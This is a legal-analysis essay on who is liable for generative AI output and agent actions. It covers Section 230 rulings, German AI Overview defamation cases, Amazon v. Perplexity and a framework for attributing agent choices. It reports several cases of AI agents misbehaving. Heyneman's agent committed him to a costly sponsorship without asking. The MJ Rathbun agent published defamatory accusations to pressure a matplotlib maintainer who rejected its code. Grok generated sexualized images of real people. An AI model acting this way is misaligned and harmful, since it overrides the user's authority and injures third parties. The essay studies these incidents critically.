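Judge Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026 for a reason unrelated to Section 230. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars most large class actions brought under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. The *Bouck* plaintiffs had sued under state law. Meta argued that if it had helped write the ads, as they claimed, they were suing over Meta's own false statements about an investment, and the act barred their suit.

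The judge agreed. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the plaintiffs tried to avoid this result by arguing that Meta's statements were not material to their decision to buy the stock. But the act barred the case if the statements were material, and Meta had not caused the loss if they weren't. A second judge dismissed two similar cases against Meta on the same ground in July. The plaintiffs could have sued under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts they could meet its demanding requirements.

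The June ruling affects only securities and leaves the reasoning about generated text intact. A customer harmed by a false medical claim would not face the same obstacle. The March ruling binds no other court, and the Ninth Circuit has not reviewed it.

Whether a court calls the company a contributor or the creator can also affect its liability. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that someone who helps another break the law is usually liable only with knowledge or intent, whereas a creator can be liable directly. Federal false advertising law, for example, does not require intent. They argue that Judge Seeborg could have rejected the Section 230 defense by finding a plausible material contribution, without calling the generated language Meta's creation. They have a point, because the narrower finding would have decided the motion and left direct liability for a case with evidence.

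### When the user supplies more than a request

Baran and colleagues think Meta should have kept its protection. They argue that a generative tool's output depends on what the user types, and that the tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Both statements are true, but a ghostwriter who depends on the client's instructions, and who may work the same way for honest and dishonest clients, still writes the book. Judge Seeborg similarly accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers" but still treated the new language as Meta's.

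Their objection is stronger when the user supplies the falsehood as well. Suppose someone tells a chatbot to write a letter falsely stating that a named neighbor has a conviction for theft. The chatbot may write three hundred new words, but the libel came from the user, so the developer can fairly compare the chatbot to an editor who tidies up a libelous post. If the chatbot adds that the neighbor also served time in prison, the comparison no longer holds for that sentence.

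Images are a harder case because a user can specify an unlawful image completely in a request that contains no image. In July 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued a user in a Texas federal court. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes *xAI v. Harwood* as one of the first cases of its kind. The company alleges that the man, whom police had arrested on child exploitation charges, breached its terms of service by using Grok to make sexual abuse material. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that the company calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

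The complaint quoted in The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* alleges that the man opened several accounts under false names and kept submitting altered versions of prompts that Grok had blocked. If this is true, he knew exactly what he wanted and that xAI prohibited it, so he bears a large share of the blame. But Grok still made the images, just as a forger makes the passport that a customer illegally orders. The user's persistence is a better argument that xAI took reasonable care than that Grok contributed nothing.

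Other allegations against xAI, which took the name SpaceXAI in July, involve no such persistence. On the social network X, people could tag Grok under someone's photograph and have it post an edited version in reply. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that, according to the plaintiffs, users soon began posting plain instructions to undress the person shown. One plaintiff says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January 2026 and discovered the next day that Grok had publicly posted a sexualized version. The company restricted the feature on 8 January. In such a case the user supplied a lawful photograph and a short request, and Grok generated everything that made the result unlawful.

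xAI told the Texas court that it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in the weeks around the new year. As The Next Web observes, the number of reports is evidence both of a working filter and of how much there was to filter.

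That proposed class action is before Judge P. Casey Pitts in San José, who also decided *Forrest*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in late September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a separate class action begun by three Tennessee teenagers gained two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, in July. Grok's maker also faces a claim in the London High Court, a consumer protection suit by the city of Baltimore and a criminal investigation in Paris. The reported rulings in San José are procedural, so it remains open whether Section 230 covers Grok's images.

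### The remix argument

A developer can also argue that the output is not new. A language model learns from text that other people wrote, and a search assistant works from other people's web pages. On this view, a generated answer only rearranges information from third parties, much as a page of search results does.

The German case LG München I (2026), 26 O 869/26, tested this argument. Two Munich publishing companies sued Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of one publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an Overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and one version advised readers not to pay unjustified bills.

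The Overview had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers. The linked pages may all have been accurate, but none of them connected the publishers with the companies in question, so the Overview's false connection was new. The publishers could not have demanded a correction from the pages' writers, who had never made the claim.

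On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held that Google's AI Overviews were the company's own statements. They did more than list results, because they answered the question with new wording and headings, and some of their claims appeared in none of the sources. The court attributed them to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. Google could also have compared each Overview with the pages it drew on, whereas a search engine cannot easily investigate whether someone else's website is accurate.

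Google replied that the links show users that the content comes from elsewhere, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could look up the truth. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The judges added that an Overview would be of little use if everyone had to check all the links anyway. I find this last argument hard to rebut, and it applies to any product whose selling point is saving people from reading the sources.

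The court therefore refused Google the protection that EU law gives to hosts. It issued an injunction against most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law grants injunctions without proof of fault, so the judgment does not settle whether Google would owe damages.

On 24 September 2026, the Aachen Regional Court extended Munich's reasoning to Google's AI Mode, which generates longer answers. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026), Pfitzer reports that AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. Google refused to act on the doctor's complaint or a later letter from his lawyer. The judges remarked that Google would have found the error if it had put his objections to its own AI. They relied on these warnings as well as on Munich's reasoning, so the decision is weaker support for holding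 a company liable before anyone complains.

A Berlin court had ruled for Google on 1 June after a perfume company objected to AI Overviews that named its brands alongside cheaper "scent twins". SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that these summaries largely matched the ordinary search results and linked each statement to its source. The court found that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's statement could encourage excessive blocking.

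The two results are compatible because trademark law and defamation law address different questions, and because the Berlin summaries stayed close to their sources while the Munich ones did not. Google has announced an appeal against the Munich judgment and told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). Google may be right that such errors are rare, but even a rare false statement has to be attributed to someone.

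The remix argument therefore has some force when an answer draws only on sources a reader can identify. Eric Goldman's blog suggests a similar distinction in US law, under which *Bouck* would remove protection from newly generated material but not from verbatim copies. The argument is weaker for text that a model produces from its training alone. Section 230 requires the information to come from "another information content provider", and a developer can rarely name who provided a particular invented sentence.

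### From the system to the company

Even if the words are new, a developer might argue that they are the model's and not the company's. An article in Reason, a US magazine, considers whether a chatbot could itself be the separate content provider that Section 230 requires. If it could, Section 230 would protect the developer. The law professor Eugene Volokh objects that if Section 230 covered a model's libels, the victim would have no one to sue.

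Section 230 already leaves some victims without compensation, for instance when nobody can trace an anonymous poster, but in those cases the law at least lets the victim sue the author. The Munich judges worried about the same gap as Volokh, because the website owners had not made the false statements and a narrow duty for Google would have left some victims without a remedy. This argument about consequences gives a court good reason not to extend a law about other people's speech to cases where there is no other person, though it can't prove that a company wrote anything.

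Chris Cox has also said that the statute he co-wrote will not be a defense when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. His opinion deserves some weight but does not bind judges, as *HomeAway* showed.

The law professor Jess Miers argues that a model's outputs express its developers' choices. Developers select the training material, reward some kinds of answer over others and write standing instructions. This argument helps a company that wants free speech protection for its model's output, but it makes immunity under Section 230 harder to claim, because the more an answer expresses the developer's choices, the less it looks like information from someone else.

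The Third Circuit drew a similar inference about TikTok's recommendations in *Anderson*. The inference was doubtful there because the videos still came from other people, but a newly generated sentence may have no other speaker. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* raises the possibility that companies whose products mix curation with creation could lose both protections. A Munich court reached a similar result when it attributed the Overviews to Google but gave the opinions in them less weight as free speech, because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

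Miers's argument does not require a developer to have chosen each sentence. If it did, it would fail, because nobody at the developer decided that the supplement was clinically proven. But a newspaper that generated its horoscopes by rolling dice would still be publishing its own horoscopes. Controlling the process and deciding to offer its results to the public seem enough to make the company the author, although this leaves open how much the company is to blame.

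### Writing and publishing in one run

A chatbot's developer can often point out that the user read the text and decided to publish it. Grok's public replies on X weakened that defense, because Grok both made the images and posted them. The person who tagged Grok had at least publicly asked for that kind of image, whereas the supplement seller asked only for higher sales and saw neither the claim nor the email before customers did.

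On the user's contribution, the case for treating the false claim as the system's is stronger than in *Bouck*. The Reuters reporter typed a fraudulent promise and the tool embellished it, while the seller typed nothing false. The link to the developer is weaker. Meta and Google ran their own AI and displayed the results on their own services, while the supplement agent's developer supplied a tool and the email went out under the seller's name. The developer controls the model, which mattered in Munich, but customers would understand the message as coming from the seller, and that kind of understanding mattered there too.

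Because Section 230 protects users of online services as well as providers, the seller could say that the developer's model provided the false claim, and the developer could say that the seller did. If courts accepted both arguments, the customer could hold neither liable, which is the gap that Volokh describes. But the statute allows the same text to have more than one content provider. A court could find that the seller commissioned the advertisement and the developer's system wrote it, and deny protection to both.

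Copying would not necessarily help either of them. While researching rivals, the agent might find a page that accurately describes another supplement as "clinically proven to lower blood pressure" and paste the phrase into the seller's advertisement. Every word would come from a third party, but the phrase was true of the rival's product and became false only when the agent applied it to the seller's.

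## Who performs an action carried out by an agent

When the supplement agent emailed the false advertisement, neither the seller nor anyone at the developer pressed "send", so it is not obvious whose act it was. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a similar question about an agent that shops on Amazon.

### Amazon's objection to the Comet assistant

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A shopper who is logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find a kettle for under $40 and buy it. The Assistant then navigates the store's pages in the shopper's account.

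Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, and it did not want Perplexity's agent, Comet, in its store. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification. It also objected that Perplexity's terms allowed it to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. A smaller complaint was that Comet did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery.

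Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In its complaint, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon argued that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful. Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

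On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that depends largely on whether the plaintiff is likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she considered only Amazon's permission relevant, so shoppers could not authorize Perplexity's access themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect. The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August.

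### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA, enacted in 1986, is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. It applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information.

The judges began with the word "whoever". They cited the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code, whose definition covers individuals, companies and other associations, and a dictionary that defines the word as "the person who". The Assistant fits neither definition, and the court wrote that, however advanced it may be, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

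This step rules out only the software as a possible intruder. Perplexity is a corporation, so it can be a "whoever", and the court still had to choose between the company and the shopper. At oral argument, Judge Eric Tung had suggested one possible analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report reposted by Stockopedia.

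The court traced the route of the data and concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. When a shopper asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the shopper's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the store, and the browser on the shopper's computer carries them out. Perplexity's servers "never directly access Amazon's servers", according to the opinion, as quoted in internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*.

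The judges supported this reading with the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applies even in a lawsuit between two companies, because the same statutory words also define the crime. According to McCarthy, the court worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent.

The California claim failed for the same reason. That statute is broader, but the court held that the inquiry still concerns "the person accessing or causing the access". The judges also thought that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

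The data's route alone does not show who accessed a computer. A hacker who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's computers also never connects to the bank directly, yet nobody would say that the laptop's owner had accessed the bank. Perplexity's case differs because the shopper asked for the visit. The holding therefore depends both on the connection running from the shopper's computer and on the shopper directing it.

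### What the court left open

The court expressly limited its opinion to "access" under the CFAA, to Amazon's website and to the evidence so far. It wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, so a trespass or negligence claim remains possible.

According to HaystackID, a legal technology supplier, the judges acknowledged that more autonomous designs could present different facts, and they did not rule on a separate fraud provision of the CFAA that Amazon had not pressed on appeal. They also left a factual dispute unresolved. Amazon alleges that after Amazon began blocking the Assistant, Perplexity changed the agent's *user-agent string*, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website.

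In a petition of 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger panel. It argued that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents" entering their secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Amazon feared the decision would "occupy the field" because there was so little other case law. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

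The lawsuit continues in the trial court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that conflicted with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon could prove that those servers connected to its store, the August decision would lose its factual basis.

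### Why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case

Judge Chesney had good reason to think the Ninth Circuit had already answered the question. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the defendant, Power, ran a website that combined people's contacts and messages from several social networks. Facebook users let Power into their accounts. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

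The Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the CFAA by continuing after the letter. It compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and enters the bank with a shotgun. The bank may eject that person even though the friend gave permission to use the box. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), written before the August decision, takes the case to mean that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have agreed to it.

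Amazon's allegations closely matched Facebook's against Power, including the letter, the block and the alleged evasion. But Power's own computers had connected to Facebook, so access was not in doubt and the dispute was about permission. In Amazon's case, the judges found that Perplexity did not access the store, so they did not need to consider whose permission it required.

*Power Ventures* therefore still governs any company whose machines log in to a website for its users. The distinction fits the statute, which prohibits access but not the supply of software. It also makes liability depend on an engineering choice, because a developer could offer shoppers almost the same service by connecting from its own machines or from the user's device. This gives developers a reason to keep the connection on the user's device.

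### A recording service and a ticket-buying program

A similar question arose in copyright law in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually known as *Cablevision*. Customers of the cable company Cablevision picked a program with their remote control, and the company's machines recorded it at its own facility instead of on a box in the customer's home. Television companies sued Cablevision for copying their programs.

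The federal appeals court in New York held that the customers made the copies. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier. It also distinguished asking an employee, who then decides to operate the copier, from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. An AI agent fits neither description well. No employee is involved, but an instruction such as "raise sales" leaves the agent to choose the steps, while "record channel 4 at nine" specifies what the machine should do.

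In *Cablevision*, the user was the one who acted, even though the company owned all the equipment. This supports the outcome in Perplexity's case but not the emphasis on whose computer makes the connection.

*Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007) had the opposite result. RMG supplied software that let ticket brokers buy large numbers of tickets before ordinary fans reached them. As Eric Goldman understands the facts, in comments published with McCarthy's post, the brokers ran the software while RMG continued to help, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A Los Angeles federal court granted an injunction against RMG, partly for copyright infringement and breach of the website's terms. The court did not base the injunction on the CFAA claim, because Ticketmaster had not shown the minimum loss that the statute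 requires.

Goldman asks whether the August ruling means that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether *RMG* means that Amazon should win on other legal theories. The second reading seems better, because the ruling covers only one statute, and a tool's maker can commit a separate wrong by building it to break the rules, even when someone else operates it.

The internetcases article focuses on how purpose-built the system is. It relies on *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a company streaming broadcast television itself performed the programs, even though its system started automatically when a subscriber chose one. Aereo had built its whole system to deliver those programs. The article treats the Assistant as a general tool because it can visit any website, but suggests that a disguise designed to get past Amazon's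 block would make Perplexity more like Aereo.

That is a good reason to care about the user-agent dispute. But under the August reasoning, the dispute may not affect the answer on access, since a false name on a request does not change which computer sent it. The disguise seems more useful to Amazon in a claim for breach of contract or trespass.

### Three changes to the facts

The holding depends on how the Assistant worked and what its users asked it to do. Changing those facts one at a time gives the following results.

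| Change | The agent is not a "person" | The user's computer connects to the website | The user directed the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on the company's servers | Still true | No longer true | Still true |
| It acts overnight on a standing instruction, from the user's computer | Still true | Still true | True only in general terms |
| It takes a step the user would have refused, from the user's computer | Still true | Still true | No longer true |

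The point about personhood holds in every variation of the case, but it never protects the company. The rule of lenity also still applies as long as the meaning of "access" is in doubt, though a court would have less doubt if the company's own machines log in.

Meta's shopping agent, Muse, is a real example of the first change. Meta released it in September 2026, and Amazon blocked it within weeks. According to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026), each user's copy runs in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer, on Meta's infrastructure. If the requests to a shop come from there, the argument about the data's route fails and the case looks much more like *Power Ventures*.

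Meta could still rely on *Cablevision* to argue that it rents each user a computer, and that people who rent a computer in a data center do their own browsing on it. This argument would be more convincing if Meta had no control over what happened on that computer. Deutscher reports that Meta can currently access the data in a user's copy, at least in theory, but is testing a version that would prevent this. A second Meta agent also reviews sensitive actions such as purchases, which suggests that the company does more than rent out hardware. A court could reasonably decide either way, but Meta's position is clearly weaker than Perplexity's.

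For the second change, suppose a shopper tells an agent on her laptop to buy a certain coffee whenever the price drops below $10, and the agent places an order while she is asleep. She still chose the product and the price, much as a Cablevision customer could choose a program that had not yet aired. The reasoning fits this case well, but it would fit Heyneman's less well, because he asked for a speaking slot at Davos and his agent agreed to a sponsorship. The Ninth Circuit relied on the Assistant's inability to "operate wholly independently". The vaguer a user's standing instruction is, the less it explains any particular step the agent takes.

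If the agent runs at night, the shopper also won't see a warning from Amazon that it has withdrawn permission, though a screenshot of the warning may go straight to Perplexity's servers. She is still the person accessing the store under the August ruling, but it would be hard to say that she knowingly ignored Amazon's refusal.

The third change creates the biggest problem. Suppose she asks the agent only to compare espresso machines and tells it not to buy anything, but it orders one for $900. Her computer sent the order, so under the data-route argument Perplexity did not access Amazon. But she did not direct the purchase, and the software is not a person. Applied to the purchase alone, this reasoning implies that nobody intentionally made it. The case now partly resembles the hijacked laptop, except that no hacker chose the step. The same difficulty arises with the intrusions by AI models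 under test in July 2026.

A court might avoid the gap by treating the whole visit as hers because she started it. That would be defensible under a law about entering computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they reach parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse parts they may enter. Someone who buys the wrong thing through their own account hasn't entered an off-limits area. But treating the whole visit as hers would work poorly for a claim about the $900, which depends on who authorized the purchase.

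### The arguments for Amazon and for Perplexity

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity directs the Assistant. The Assistant needs instructions from Perplexity's servers to navigate the store. The court took this as a sign that the Assistant is not independent, but it also shows that Perplexity takes part in every visit, unlike an ordinary browser company, which does not look at the page and decide where to click next. The argument is strongest under the California statute, because a company that sends an instruction to click seems to be "causing the access" even if someone else's computer carries it out. The court's reasoning on this point may be the least convincing part of its decision.

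Amazon also has a plausible claim to decide how businesses deal with its store. When it blocked Muse in September, it compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shopper's consent doesn't replace Amazon's, just as a customer can't sign a restaurant up to a delivery service. The comparison is weaker for an agent that does only what the customer could do by hand, because Amazon has already agreed to sell to that customer.

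In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the EFF argued that the CFAA requires access and that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The AI research group EleutherAI and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the brief. Browser makers have a stake because, if supplying software that visits a website counts as visiting it, a website owner could send a browser company a letter and make the company guilty of a computer crime when its customers browse the site as usual.

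ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) raises concerns about how Judge Chesney's approach would affect research. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which joined the brief, explains that journalists and academics study online platforms with scrapers and browser extensions, which often depend on volunteers who share access to their accounts. A platform that researchers are investigating has an obvious motive to refuse permission. Under Judge Chesney's approach, that refusal could expose the researchers to a hacking claim even if the volunteers were willing.

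These arguments are good reasons to read a criminal statute narrowly. They are weaker against a contract or tort claim, where a court can consider the disguise, the warnings and the actual harm without making anyone a criminal. The Ninth Circuit limited its holding to the CFAA, so both sides could still be partly right.

### The user's exposure

If the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon, the shopper also breaks Amazon's rules. The judges note in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users too. That would be an odd result, since the judges invoked lenity partly to protect users.

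For most shoppers, the risk of a hacking claim seems small. Amazon invited them to open their accounts, and the court in *Power Ventures* held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough for CFAA liability. Power's access became unlawful only after it received the letter from Facebook.

But Amazon has begun to give individual notice. Constantin reports that in September, people who sent Muse to the store saw a popup stating that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A shopper who closes the popup and sends the agent back has received something like Facebook's letter. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon has refused access to the agent, not the customer. Amazon would also be more likely to close a customer's account than to sue over a small purchase.

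Business users could have more at stake. If courts applied the same reasoning to email, the supplement seller would be the person who sent the false advertisement to every customer on the list, because the seller set the agent to work, even though the seller never read the advertisement.

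## Where the choice passes from the user to the system

The supplement seller may count as the person who sent the false email, but the seller never chose to claim that the product lowers blood pressure. That choice passed to the system somewhere between the instruction to raise sales and the finished advertisement. "The user did it with a tool" and "the agent did it by itself" can both be true of the same run, because they can describe different steps.

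### A property of one step

Whether the choice passed to the system depends on who decided the feature that makes a step harmful, such as the false medical claim in the supplement example or the promise to pay in Heyneman's case. If the user's instructions called for that feature, or the user knowingly approved it, the choice was the user's. If the instructions left it open and the agent decided it during the run, the choice passed to the system at that step.

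Deciding what a step contains is different from causing it, performing it or being to blame for it. The supplement seller's instruction caused every step of the run, and under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity, the seller may also have performed the mailing. But the seller could have done both without choosing the words "clinically proven". Even if the system chose them, the seller may still be to blame for carelessly leaving medical advertising to an agent and not reading it.

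The seller chose the product and the budget, while the agent chose the audience and the claim. A single label for the whole incident would hide this division. If the seller had chosen the audience too, the agent would still have chosen the claim.

### Yao's three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* also classifies steps instead of incidents. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action through plans. On his account, a plan is a commitment as well as a prediction about what one will do. It rules out other options and guides the smaller plans within it. Someone who intends to catch a train at 8 p.m. cannot rationally also intend to be at a concert across town at that time.

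Bratman extended the theory to people who act together. Each must intend that they act jointly, and their smaller plans must fit together, so that each relies on the other's part. They must also adjust to one another and stay committed, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. These conditions distinguish two people moving a piano, who normally meet them all, from two people who happen to walk the same way down a street, who meet none.

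Yao does not think AI agents meet Bratman's conditions, because current systems have no such intentions or commitments. But agents imitate some of the outward signs, such as adjusting to feedback and dividing a goal into steps, and users often respond by trusting them as they would a competent partner and checking less. Yao therefore uses the conditions as a list of things that can go wrong. In the Davos case, the smaller plans did not fit together because Heyneman's plan contained no sponsorship.

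Yao derives three kinds of interaction from this. In *pure tool use*, a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a text editor. In *joint planning*, the person and the AI system each supply part of the plan. Usually the person sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, but sometimes the system proposes something and a person carries it out. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), for example, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed.

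The third kind is *autonomous drift*, in which the agent's steps lose their connection to anything the user asked for. Yao's example draws on lawsuits against the companion chatbot company Character Technologies. A chatbot talks with a vulnerable user over a long period and gradually begins to encourage self-harm, though nobody asked it to.

To sort a particular harmful step, Yao asks four questions that a log of the run could answer:

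1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's stated subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, in the ordinary way that means connect to ends?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Such a step is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or reaches outside the user's usual environment.

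If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the step counts as joint planning, even if the user would have forbidden it. If there is no connection, or the agent pursued a new goal that it never proposed to the user, the step is drift. The fourth question establishes whether the agent should have asked first, but does not by itself determine the category. Yao then matches the categories to existing liability rules, such as those for contractors and employees.

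The second question sorts most of the cases, but it differs slightly from asking who chose the harmful feature. An agent can stay faithful to the user's goal and still choose, without the user's input, the one thing that causes the harm. The choice can therefore pass to the system even in joint planning, and it almost certainly does in cases of drift.

### The Davos sponsorship

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* report, describes Heyneman's agent as "going against his original instructions", while in Yao's retelling it went beyond them. The difference affects who made the choice to spend money. If Heyneman had told the agent not to, he had already decided and the agent broke his instruction. If he had not mentioned money, the agent filled a gap he had left. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, said in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should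 you let them?* that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. A request to get a slot by any means and also to keep costs down would be an example. None of the three accounts quotes the prompt.

Yao's questions are still fairly easy to answer. Heyneman set a goal, and the agent's messages and negotiations connect that goal to the bill. The connection would be closer if the money was a fee for the speaking slot itself, as CBS News describes it. The agent evidently had permission to send messages, but it is uncertain whether it also had permission to accept contracts. It certainly crossed a high-risk boundary by committing Heyneman to a large payment without asking him.

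Yao therefore treats the case as joint planning in which the agent chose the means, rather than as drift. This seems right, because sponsoring an event is an ordinary way to get onto its stage, whereas a drifting agent might have pursued something unrelated. The problem was that Heyneman couldn't afford the sponsorship.

Heyneman did not decide on the commitment unless his prompt gave the agent authority to spend. The agent may not have decided all of it either, since the Swiss businessman could have proposed the sponsorship and named the price, leaving the agent only to accept. But the acceptance created the bill. A buyer's representative who agrees to a bad price has likewise made the harmful choice, even if the seller proposed it.

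Lee told the *Times* that a user might let a bot draft any number of emails but stop it from sending any without checking with the user first. If Heyneman's agent had worked that way, he would have woken up to a draft acceptance, and the only step that cost him money, sending it, would have been his choice.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. The agent was responding to a task labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request on 11 February. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) explains that matplotlib already prohibited contributions from autonomous agents.

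The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. In the post, it complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. That was close to the truth, though it was project policy rather than Shambaugh's personal decision. The harm came from the personal accusations, including that Shambaugh was insecure and guarding his territory, and from what he calls obvious factual hallucinations.

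The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduces their statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" and had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog frequently about the work. Most of the operator's later messages were a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies commissioning the attack or reading it before publication, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports.

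Assuming the statement is true, the choices divide as follows.

| Stage | What the operator settled | What the agent settled |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The goal, the blog, and replies without asking | Which projects and bugs to work on |
| Writing the post | At most a combative tone | The target, the accusations and the invented facts |
| Publishing it | That posts would appear without review | That this post would appear |

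Yao divides the incident at the same points and sees the writing stage as a move from joint planning toward drift, because the operator's instructions gave no basis for a personal attack. Yao's second question makes that less certain. Shambaugh believes the post was an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If the agent's log showed that subgoal, the attack would be an ugly means to the operator's goal rather than a new goal. The agent would have been pressuring a maintainer who had refused the approval it needed, a tactic people also use.

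So the category depends partly on how broadly one describes the goal. Pressuring a maintainer might help an agent get its code merged, but it hardly helps the agent improve scientific software. Under either description, though, the system chose what accusations to make.

The operator's statement may be false. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human pretending to be an agent wrote it or prompted it by hand. If the operator ordered the attack, the choice never passed to the system, which only wrote the post.

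Shambaugh argues for autonomy from the speed of the research and writing, the difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's, and the lack of any further attacks. In an earlier post on the forensics, Shambaugh also showed that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence that nobody directed the attack, since an operator could type an order in a few seconds. The agent later commented that its operator had offered guidance only after the incident, but it also suggested in that comment that it had deployed itself, so the comment deserves little weight. The case against autonomy is that the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and had an obvious interest in playing down any involvement.

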